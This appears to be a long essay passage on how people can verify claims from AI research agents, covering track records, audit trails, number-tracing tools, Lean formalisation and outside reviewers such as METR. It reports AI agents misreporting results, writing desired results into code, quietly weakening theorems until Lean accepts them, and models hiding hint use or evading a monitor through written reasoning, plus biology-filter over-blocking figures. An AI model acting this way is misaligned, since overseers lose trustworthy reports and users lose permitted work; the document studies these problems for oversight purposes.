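The European rocket Ariane 5 used guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the software failed to convert the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format too small to hold it. The rocket went off course, began to break up and destroyed itself. Durán traces the failure to engineers who reused the software without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path.

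In that case, the same software ran on a different rocket. With AI, developers often replace the model itself, even when the task stays the same. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, notes that separately trained systems can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. Two versions of a research agent could therefore both be 95% reliable but make different mistakes. Users who had learned to double-check the old version's weak points would be checking the wrong claims.

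A defender of the view could reply that the developer's procedure for training and testing models also has a track record. If each of the last eight versions was at least as reliable as the one before, the ninth probably will be too. This is some evidence, but eight versions is a small sample, and developers keep changing the procedure.

Retesting gives better evidence. If the new version's true error rate is e, the chance that it gets n independent test claims all right is (1 − e)^n, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. So 300 correct claims in a row are good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, and it takes about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The test questions should be new, because the model may have seen old ones in training.

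Retesting is too slow for long-range forecasts. Nobody can score a ten-year forecast until the ten years have passed, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model many times. Anyone who relies on such a forecast has to assume that skill at shorter forecasts carries over to longer ones.

### How stakes and users change what is reliable enough

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism needs to say more about how reliable a system must be. In a well-known example they use, you want to make a deposit on a Friday, but the queue at the bank is long, and you remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would cost you a small fine, your memory is good enough and you can go home. If it would be disastrous, you should check the opening hours, though your evidence is the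 same. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that when more is at stake, a process has to produce a higher share of truths to count as reliable. Some philosophers reply that the stakes affect only what you should do, not what you know, but they agree that you should check the hours when missing the deposit would be disastrous.

How reliable a system must be depends on how the loss from an error compares with the gain from a success. Suppose acting on a true claim gains G, acting on a false one loses L, and a share p of the claims are true. Acting is beneficial on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that p must be greater than L/(G + L). If L is nine times G, the system must be right more than 90% of the time. If L is 999 times G, it must be right more than 99.9% of the time. A system with a 95% record meets the first requirement but not the second, so a certificate that simply calls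 it "reliable" would be of little use.

Averages can also hide rare but terrible mistakes. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that one serious enough error can be a reason to stop trusting a system, even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán discusses NarxCare, a program that wrongly flagged a patient as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán thinks people should first check whether an error was random, for instance by running the program again. If it recurs, they should look for what their tests missed, and experts should debate whether the program still deserves trust. This is a reasonable way to judge the program, but a wrongly flagged patient also needs someone to correct the mistake. Koskinen's objection that an opaque system leaves people with nobody to trust is hard to answer in such a case.

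Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability belongs to the user and the system together. Their example is a robot that researchers are developing to help emergency services with hazards such as dirty bombs. Its display might label an object "door, 100%". A novice could conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits would be more cautious. The robot's radiation map is designed for solid sources, and a police officer who doesn't know this might misread it in a contaminated laboratory.

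A system and a skilled user together can be more reliable than the system alone. Suppose a system makes 100 claims and 90 are true. A user who accepts them all will be right 90% of the time. A trained user who rejects eight of the ten false claims, and mistakenly rejects five true ones, accepts 87 claims, of which 85, or nearly 98%, are true.

Most users can't assess all this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to test how well people and systems work together. Developers would have to give the certifiers a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, the design choices behind them, and the problems the developers expect. The certifiers would need some knowledge of how the system works, so even a view based on track records requires some transparency.

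### What the view demands in practice

A developer who wanted people to rely on unexplained results would have to publish a track record for each model version and each kind of claim. The record should include how many claims the testers checked, how they chose them, how many were true and how serious the errors were. The testers should draw claims at random from the system's ordinary work. If the developer picks them, readers won't know how often the system fails, which is also the problem with OpenAI's ten theorems, since they came without a count of failed attempts.

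A "version" of a research agent has to include its instructions, search tools and data sources as well as its model. Changing any of these can change which mistakes the agent makes, so each significant change calls for a new test. Until the results are in, users should treat the new version as unproven. Developers could help by keeping the old version available in the meantime, since its record is useful only while people can still use that version.

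The main obstacle is the time it takes to find out what is true. A computer can check 300 proofs quickly, but an economist who needs a day to check each claim would take more than a year to check 300. If the developer released a new version every three months, keeping the record current for that one kind of claim would take about five economists working full time.

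## The view that each claim must carry evidence others can check

A system that is right 95% of the time is still wrong about one claim in twenty, and its track record doesn't show which claims are wrong. People who hold this view therefore want each claim to come with evidence that outsiders can check, whether the system is new or has an excellent record. Such evidence helps most with original results and new versions of a system, for which a track record is weakest. Checking a claim is also easier for readers than understanding the whole report, because an auditor can check one number without following the rest.

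### What an AI system should be able to show

Marchal and colleagues at Google made a detailed case for this view in March 2026. They argue that an AI system needs competence, falsifiability and what they call epistemically virtuous behaviour before people can trust it as a source of knowledge.

Developers would demonstrate the system's competence through expert-supervised tests in each field before it came into wide use. The system should get facts right and distinguish established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation. It should also keep its knowledge consistent as things change. For instance, a system that learns there is a new pope should also revise its account of the Catholic Church's views. Virtuous behaviour means avoiding false statements, being honest about the limits of one's knowledge and revising beliefs when the evidence changes. Marchal and colleagues judge this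 by what the system does, regardless of its internal states.

Falsifiability means that the system presents its claims in a way that would let other people prove them wrong. On request, it would supply an audit trail covering:

- the evidence behind the conclusion
- how it reached the conclusion and which tools it used
- its criteria for accepting or rejecting sources
- how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence
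- the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold.

Marchal and colleagues compare an AI system's audit trail to the methods section of a scientific paper. Suppose a system forecasts that a country will tighten its rules on data centres within five years. Nobody can check today whether the forecast is right. But if the audit trail shows that the forecast is based on three speeches by one minister, and would no longer hold if that minister left office, a reader can look up the speeches and watch whether the minister stays in office.

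Tests of competence and good behaviour assess the system as a whole, so a reliabilist would want them too. Falsifiability applies to individual claims, and it becomes more important as systems improve. Once a system knows more than its testers, they can no longer simply mark its answers right or wrong. Marchal and colleagues expect testers will then have to judge whether its reasoning is plausible, consistent and open to testing.

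They also want records that trace a claim from one AI system to the next. In one scenario, a system picks up a fictional story on social media about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news. Other systems read the report and repeat it, so the story appears to come from many sources. They suggest that each system carry a secure credential identifying its developer and model version, and that systems log their queries and answers to one another in a format nobody can alter afterwards. A reader could then follow all the reports back to the original post.

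### From a reported number to the run that produced it

A hypothetical example shows how such a record could work for an experiment. A research agent trains a program to recognise plant diseases from photos. The agent's paper reports that the program identifies 91.4% of test photos correctly, averaged over three runs, compared with 90.6% for the best existing program.

The first step is to log every run, including the version of the code, the data, the settings, the result and the seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. The computer that runs the experiments should write the log automatically, because an agent that keeps its own log could leave things out or get them wrong. The log should also include failed and abandoned runs, so that a reader can see whether the agent made three runs or made thirty and reported the best three.

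Next, the agent links each claim to its source. The figure of 91.4% links to a particular line in a results file, and a statement about earlier research links to the passage that supports it.

Then a person or a program checks the link. In this case the file contains 91.4%, but only as the result of the first run. The other two runs scored 89.7% and 90.1%, so the average is 90.4%, which is lower than the existing program's score. The paper's main conclusion is therefore false, even though the agent didn't invent any of its data.

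Finally, the developer publishes the record with the paper so that others can repeat the check. Some proposals would extend this well beyond science. Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes tools that would let anyone who comes across a claim instantly see where it came from and how robust it is.

### Research systems that keep records

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and elsewhere built XCIENTIST, a research agent based on steps like these, and describe it in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). XCIENTIST draws on a database of methods, results and quoted passages from about 50,000 computer science papers, and keeps its ideas linked to those passages. Before each experiment, it writes a "validation contract" that lists the code, comparisons and output files the experiment must produce. One part of the system carries out the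 experiment, and a separate part inspects the files before the project moves on.

Wang and colleagues want to prevent "claim drift", in which a system keeps presenting a claim as supported even though it no longer matches the evidence. A cited paper may not support the idea, the code may not implement the idea, or the experiment may not support the conclusion. In one project, XCIENTIST tried to improve an existing traffic forecaster, Graph WaveNet, by adding corrections to its predictions. The first version of the code replaced Graph WaveNet altogether and performed worse. Anyone who saw only the score might have concluded that corrections don't help, although nobody had tested them. Later versions restored Graph WaveNet, and the final one reduced its average error from 1.588 to 1.556.

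Wang and colleagues then audited XCIENTIST and three other research systems on three tasks. They measured the share of claims that either conflicted with the evidence or could not be checked from the records. Depending on the task and the type of link, that share was 4% to 17% for XCIENTIST and 10% to 100% for the others. Missing records explain most of the difference, since the audit confirmed a conflict in only 3 of 362 checks on XCIENTIST and 14 of 344 on the other systems.

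In a follow-up, an AI model with web access looked for more evidence on the 172 claims from the other systems that the first audit could not settle. It found support for 113 and a mismatch in 34, and could not resolve the other 25. So a claim without a record was usually sound, but about one in five was not, and a reader could not tell which. The size of XCIENTIST's advantage is less certain, since its own developers ran the audit and each system made different claims.

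Few developers publish enough for this kind of audit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 working systems, most of them for AI research, to find out what an outsider could inspect. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems and the prompts, the instructions given to the model, for 71%. For only 38% had they released the seeds or step-by-step traces needed to reproduce a run. Without those, a reader who reruns the code and gets a different number can't tell whether the paper was wrong or the original run was lucky. For about two-thirds of the systems, developers disclosed how they had selected the results they reported, and for 38% they described any method of checking that a finding was new.

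The figures for released material are fairly dependable, since a second person who classified ten of the systems agreed with the first 90% of the time. Agreement on selection and novelty was only 60%, although the second person had read only the abstracts. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs. They point out that the field once kept better records, with the robot Adam and its predecessor logging their hypotheses and the source of each claim in machine-readable form.

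### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers written by nine AI research agents and found that most of the unsupported numbers were not made up, although people often assume such numbers are. The papers came from a public benchmark that had also released the agents' working files, so the researchers could look for where each number came from.

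The benchmark's AI judge found that the paper did not match the code in 52% of its checks on that question, and that numbers could not be traced in 38%. One typical paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. The judge found signs of outright cheating, such as writing a desired result directly into the code, in about 1% of the relevant checks.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers by hand. Of these, 45 were not results, but mostly settings that the agent had chosen. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the correct result. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and six did not appear in the files. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that were likely to be traceable. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers appear in the files but belong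 to something else.

Some of the mistakes would be hard for any reader to spot:

| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| The new method's error, 0.045 | A standard deviation from a different run |
| The new method's accuracy score, 0.9992 | The score of the older method it was meant to beat |
| An average over three runs | The result of one run |
| A multiplier for computing cost, 1.57 | The number of seconds that one step took |

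Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier papers, and the agents seem to have calculated others while writing without saving the results, so even these six weren't clearly invented.

A useful check has to establish which result each number in the paper came from. Searching the agent's files for each number approved 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones, because most of them did appear in the files.

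Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does this without using a language model. For each number, it finds every matching entry in the results files and compares the words around the number in the paper, C, with the words that label the entry, E. The score is the number of words they share, adjusted so that long, generic labels don't match everything:

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

If the sentence has eight relevant words and the label has four, with three in common, there are nine different words. The score is 3 / (√9 × √8), or about 0.35, and the program requires at least 0.12. The program also repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, which for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the original number only if that number scores higher than all ten, which guards against chance matches in files full of similar values.

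One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", gave it a score of 0.38 and certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the result, and the human labeller agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

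Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. But it certifies only about 23% of the results in a typical paper. Of the numbers it didn't certify, 57% were traceable in one sample and 72% in the other, so an editor who treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending uncertified numbers to a person.

When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the human labellers, it recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted only seven. The two work well together. In a test on numbers not used to tune the program, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable.

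AI judges also disagreed about whole papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 30 papers that the benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, had already graded for integrity, along with the same instructions. GPT-6 Astra passed six and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. Each judge nearly always gave the same result when it graded a paper again, so rerunning one judge would not have revealed the disagreement. Both ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight ones) in the same order. Comparisons between groups may therefore hold under a different judge, but saying that a paper "passed an integrity check" means little unless the reader knows which judge checked it. The two judges ran in different software, so the difference in their grades may not come from the models alone.

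A judge may also look at too little of a paper. The benchmark's judge gave one agent an average integrity score of 93%, but the program could certify only 14% of that agent's numbers, compared with 63% for another agent with a similar score. The judge applied only two or three tests of traceability per paper, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the first agent got its headline numbers right and kept poorer track of the rest. They have not labelled enough of its numbers to be sure.

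The study covers one benchmark, in computing and the physical sciences. Both labellers were authors, though they agreed on 94% of the numbers they both labelled. The study's most practical suggestion, which doesn't depend on the exact rates, is that agents insert numbers into their papers directly from the results files instead of retyping them. This would eliminate most of these mistakes.

### Formal verification as evidence

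A formal proof is stronger evidence than any log, because readers can check it without knowing how it was produced. Someone who doubts a proof in Lean can run the checking program on their own computer. Ding and colleagues rank proof checkers highest among ways to verify AI research, above experiments and tests of code, and place another model's opinion near the bottom.

The main weakness is the translation from English into Lean. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a standard theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its own edges, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive. The paper gives three plausible Lean versions:

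- One is correct.
- One omits the condition that the set must contain at least one point. This makes it false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum.
- One is true but trivial. It amounts to saying that for every point in the set, there is a point where the function is at least as high, and any point can serve as its own example.

Lean would reject any attempted proof of the false version, but it would accept a one-line proof of the trivial version. A reader who saw only the theorem's name and Lean's approval might think a computer had verified the real theorem. If the trivial version entered a shared library, later authors could cite it as if it were the real one.

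Translation can also hide mistakes that the checker was supposed to find. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls it silent correction when a false statement in English becomes a true one in Lean. *LeanSide* (2026) measured how often an AI system that translates students' proofs changes their meaning. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate about ten times as high for the incorrect steps. In a common case, a student made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't fit together. Lean can't process such a step, so the system kept adjusting it until Lean accepted it, which removed the error. The rate may be different for research papers, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes reliable translation by AI as a major open problem.

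Developers have tried to reduce the risk through instructions. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) prints its instructions to an AI translator, which forbid it to weaken a theorem to make the proof go through and tell it to leave a gap if it gets stuck. Lean marks such gaps with the word "sorry", and the instructions state that "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." *AIProver* (2026) has its system match each clause of the English theorem to the part of the Lean statement that expresses it, then look for anything in the Lean statement that is missing from the English, such as an extra condition.

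It is safer for a person to make this comparison, because a model that misunderstood a theorem the first time may well misunderstand it again. The work is usually manageable, since a statement and its definitions tend to be far shorter than the proof.

Even with a perfect translation, a Lean proof might not follow the argument in the paper. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out that people need the two to match if they want more than a yes-or-no verdict. A theorem can be true, and its Lean proof valid, while the English proof contains a mistake. This matters little to an engineer who only wants to use the theorem, but a student who studies the English proof would learn the mistake.

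A valid proof doesn't show that a result is new or important. Lean accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it would accept a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and it doesn't search the literature for earlier proofs of the same theorem. People need separate evidence for novelty, and importance is a matter of judgement. Most claims outside mathematics can't be formalised completely. Lean could confirm that a conclusion about taxes follows from an economist's assumptions, but not that taxpayers behave as the economist assumes.

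### Objections to relying on records

The audit trail that Marchal and colleagues propose includes the system's own account of its reasoning, which may not be accurate. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

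These figures may make the problem look worse than it is. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape a model's written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Both models are also old now.

A misleading explanation may be worse than none. Exame reports a simulated security test in which one OpenAI model looked for violations by another. It missed 19% of them when it saw only a record of the other model's actions, and 51% when it also read the other model's full reasoning. OpenAI did not report the number of cases or explain the result, but a plausible reason is that the written reasoning made bad actions look justified.

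People who favour records can reply that the best ones don't depend on the system's account of itself. The checking program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote accepts only results files as evidence, not the agent's notes or prose. Lean proofs don't need the system's account either, but long-range forecasts do. A reader can confirm that a forecast's sources exist, but not that the model weighted them as its account describes. Marchal and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually be able to check this by examining a model's internal computations, though they accept that such methods may not work on the largest models.

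Meanwhile, models may be writing out less reasoning for people to read. OpenAI researchers who studied models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that newer ones can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps in detail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

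Records also take effort to keep and to use. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could run their program on only 102 of the benchmark's 135 submissions, mostly because the others had files too large for their storage or took too long to process. More detail doesn't always help readers. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people faced with complex explanations either ignored them or trusted the system more merely because it had offered one. They suggest showing a short answer first and letting readers open the evidence behind any claim they doubt.

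Some evidence should not be public. Marchal and colleagues warn that records of who created what, and on whose authority, could become a tool for surveillance. The underlying data may also be private. If a research agent finds a drug's side effect in hospital records, the hospital can't publish the patients' files to let others trace each number. It could let an independent verifier inspect them in confidence, but everyone else would have to take the verifier's word for what the files contain.

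## The view that results should be published freely and checked by many independent bodies

A verifier that inspects a hospital's files in confidence will persuade only the people who trust it. People who hold the fourth view therefore want many independent bodies to check AI systems, so that nearly everyone can find a competent one they trust. They also want results published even when a government or a company wants to suppress them.

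### Finnveden's proposals

In the essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposes several norms for AI knowledge producers:

- Governments, companies and social pressure should suppress as few results as possible.
- Producers should be open about how they reached their results.
- A non-partisan government agency should use AI to inform policy, or check whether other AI systems in government are seeking the truth.
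- As many groups as possible should be able to trust some technically skilled institution to verify claims about AI methods.
- Researchers should develop excellent tests of how well AI systems find out what is true.

Finnveden's *Project ideas* (Forethought, 2024) describes an agency for AI modeled on the Congressional Budget Office. Congress set up that office in the 1970s to reduce its own dependence on the Office of Management and Budget, whose director the president appoints. A similar agency for AI could let governments avoid relying on advice from companies' AI systems, or from systems that one party controls.

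Better tests matter most for long-range forecasts. Finnveden suggests training a model only on text that is, say, more than 30 years old and asking it to forecast what happened next, so that researchers could score its forecasts immediately. This is hard because websites update old articles in ways that reveal later events, and there may be too little old text to train a capable model. Adding text generated by a current model could leak knowledge of the present. In another test, one team would try to make an AI adviser subtly misleading in forecasts of up to a year ahead, and researchers would see whether the people it advised noticed. If those people didn't notice, they would probably also miss misleading advice about the next 30 years.

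Outsiders could also judge a model by how its developer trained it. The developer might publish the principles it trained the model to follow and explain how it collected and filtered its data, without releasing the data. People may not believe a company's account of its own methods, so Finnveden suggests outside auditors and good policies for whistleblowers. A government with its own AI researchers could repeat the main experiments, or even a whole training run. Most people can't do any of this, so they will have to rely on a track record or someone else's endorsement.

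### Why Finnveden wants to start early

Finnveden expects people to accept a method more readily before they know whose beliefs it will contradict. Suppose two parties disagree about whether immigration lowers wages. Each expects a good method to support its own view, so both might agree in advance to give weight to an AI system that passes certain tests. Once the system has given its answer, the party whose view it contradicts has a reason to find fault with the tests.

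This opportunity may already be shrinking. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI", which suggests that some people believe the models are biased towards a particular side.

Early choices could also become entrenched. An institution needs years to earn a reputation for accuracy, so one that starts first may keep its lead. People who are bad at judging evidence may not recognise better methods, so a poor start can make later improvement less likely. Some might ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, and never discover that one of those views was correct. Finnveden considers these arguments plausible but not solid. They are reasons for care as well as speed, since an early start could entrench a bad verifier as easily as a good one.

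Finnveden would like AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful analytical systems at about the same time, so that each can check the others. Sitra (2026), Finland's public innovation fund, similarly argues that concentrated power over knowledge in AI development is as serious a problem for democracies as concentrated economic and technological power.

### Why several verifiers may persuade more people than one

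Suppose a research agent concludes that a rise in the minimum wage eliminated almost no jobs, a result the left would welcome. A conservative reader gives the finding a 50% chance of being true. The reader expects a left-leaning verifier to approve such a finding 95% of the time if it is true and 60% if it is false, so that verifier's approval should raise the reader's confidence to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. The reader expects a right-leaning verifier to approve it 80% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false, so its approval should raise the reader's confidence to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10), or 89%. If the finding had pleased the right instead, a progressive reader would have learned more from the left-leaning verifier's approval.

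A single body could persuade readers with opposing views only if they all believed it was neutral. With several bodies, readers don't have to agree on which one is neutral. Some institutions draw expert panels from opposing viewpoints for the same reason.

Verifiers with different politics will sometimes disagree, and readers may then believe the one on their own side. The disagreement can still be useful if the verifiers publish their reasons, because others can see whether they differ over the data or over what counts as a lost job. A worse danger is that a developer will approach several verifiers and publicise only the one that approves. Readers need to know who chose the verifier and whether any others declined to endorse the result.

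Finnveden also suggests that groups with different politics could train their own truth-seeking AI systems and see whether their answers agree. Agreement would be good evidence that no group had deliberately slanted its system, because its opponents would have no reason to copy the slant. It would be weaker evidence that the answer is true, because systems trained on the same web pages can share the mistakes on those pages. If their errors correlated at 0.59, as different models' numerical estimates did, five systems would be worth only about one and a half independent ones. A verifier that collected new data, such as payroll records never put online, would probably add more than a sixth system.

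### METR's review of an Anthropic risk claim

One body that already checks AI companies' claims is METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded the American nonprofit in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

In October 2026 METR published a review of one part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. A year without a catastrophe would not settle a claim like this, because that is the likely outcome whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%.

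*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. If so, this reason for reassurance will weaken as the models improve.

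Jurkovic and colleagues could not rule out misalignment. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for ruling it out confidently, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, with no way to discover the mistake.

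Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither. METR says it made small changes after Anthropic's comments, and that these did not affect its conclusions. Even so, a right of veto makes published reviews harder to interpret. If a company received ten reviews, four of them critical, and vetoed three of the critical ones, the public would see seven reviews, only one of them critical.

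METR had much better access for its next review, on the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic shared extensive internal data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but they thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

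Four METR researchers also spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was progressing, and estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. OpenAI then published research on its own models that found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. Without the redacted data, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's research really had accelerated more or the two groups had measured it differently.

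### Who pays and who grants access

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its reviews. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. METR uses the tokens for evaluations and for its own research and engineering, so a company that withdrew them would disrupt more than its own review.

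The companies also decide which outside evaluators get access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better than those for the October review, but Anthropic grants them as a matter of policy, and METR has no legal right to them.

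Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners. The number of examiners also differs. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. More money might not solve this soon, since Barnes has said that METR is struggling to hire enough researchers.

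Not everyone accepts that METR is independent, either. The conservative outlet The Blaze rejected METR in *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), mainly because of its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The left-leaning Mother Jones pointed out instead that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that one co-author of the study of Anthropic's progress had received a job offer from Anthropic during the project. The co-author declined the offer, and METR's new rules would require anyone in that position to step aside.

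The Blaze's article doesn't identify a mistake in METR's work, so it supports Finnveden's claim that one verifier won't be enough better than it supports the claim that METR is wrong. Readers of The Blaze might listen to a competent conservative body that had seen the same files, but the evaluators Anthropic named in October didn't include one.

### Withholding dangerous findings

Finnveden asks for minimal censorship but doesn't say what should be censored. Publishing everything causes problems even when the results are harmless, as mathematicians complained when OpenAI released hundreds of proofs. The case for withholding a result is strongest when it would help attackers before anyone could defend against them.

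Anthropic faced this problem with its Mythos models in February 2026. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that the first of these models could have given attackers previously unknown ways to break into every major operating system and browser. Anthropic at first shared it only with selected partners, so they could repair important software, and did not make models of this class generally available until June. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a defence of the delay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wrote that many companies had used the time to secure their systems, and that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead over its competitors.

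This delay is easier to defend than most secrecy, because Anthropic announced it, gave a reason and ended it within about four months. But the public had little way to check whether it was necessary. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's word for it, partly because the world's biggest technology and security firms were cooperating and the story would have been exposed as false if the flaws weren't real. The delay also conflicted with Finnveden's hope that rival groups would get powerful systems at about the same time, because it let one company decide who could defend themselves first.

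Withholding can last much longer in biology than in software, because developing a vaccine takes more time than repairing a program. Anthropic's models block many biology requests in case they could help someone build a weapon. Amodei accepts that this frustrates legitimate biologists, and says that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Suppose ten in a million biology requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. For every million requests, it would block about ten dangerous ones and 10,000 harmless ones, any of which could have led to a useful result.

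Strict filters can also fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological filters that it had previously missed.

Independent verifiers are especially valuable when evidence would be dangerous to publish, because they can examine it on the public's behalf. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's report. But CNA reports that SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, which means it needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio therefore has the least freedom to publish in the field where the public most needs to rely on a verifier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. The company could let SecureBio publish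 its overall verdict without approval while still requiring it to keep the dangerous details secret.

### Political control of results

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, forbid services offered to the public from generating content that undermines state power or national unity, and require them to uphold "core socialist values". The government justifies the rules on grounds of national security and the public interest. The rules also prohibit discrimination and harmful false information, which worry people in democracies too. A defender of the rules could add that an AI system can spread a false rumour to millions of people before anyone refutes it.

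The officials who decide whether a result is harmful are also the ones it might embarrass. Suppose a research agent estimates how many people died in the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961. The rules would not stop a university from running the study, because they exempt systems that universities and companies don't offer to the public. But a public chatbot might have to leave out the answer, and its users couldn't tell whether nobody had studied the question or someone had suppressed the result. When Anthropic held back Mythos, by contrast, people knew what was being withheld.

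The American rules are much narrower. Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. It doesn't limit what companies may offer everyone else. Supporters can point to Google's image generator, which in 2024 showed historical figures, including America's founders, as the wrong race. An agency that relied on slanted analysis could make bad decisions without knowing why.

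Critics can reply that the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and names no right-wing dogma. Suppose an AI agent studies hiring records and finds that employers are less likely to interview applicants with typically Black names. An agency might treat this as a truthful finding, which the order protects, or as ideology, which it forbids. A developer that wants federal contracts might train its models to avoid the subject, suppressing such results even though no official had asked it to. Finnveden foresaw a similar risk in laws against AI falsehoods, which could be useful if officials applied them reasonably but could also be used to push political agendas.

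The order does let developers show compliance by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results, which is close to the transparency Finnveden wants. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on putting the two principles into contracts, and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Congress had wanted to balance that office's influence when it created the Congressional Budget Office. Under Finnveden's proposal, a non-partisan body would judge whether the government's AI systems were neutral.

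## How truthfully AI research agents report their work

A verifier can check whether an AI system did the work its paper describes, which is a simpler question than whether the system is politically neutral. A computer can do most of the checking if the work is a proof in Lean, but if it is an experiment, someone has to compare the paper with the code and logs. Researchers who did this in 2025 and 2026 found that most agents often misreport their work, but that the best ones have improved quickly.

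### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

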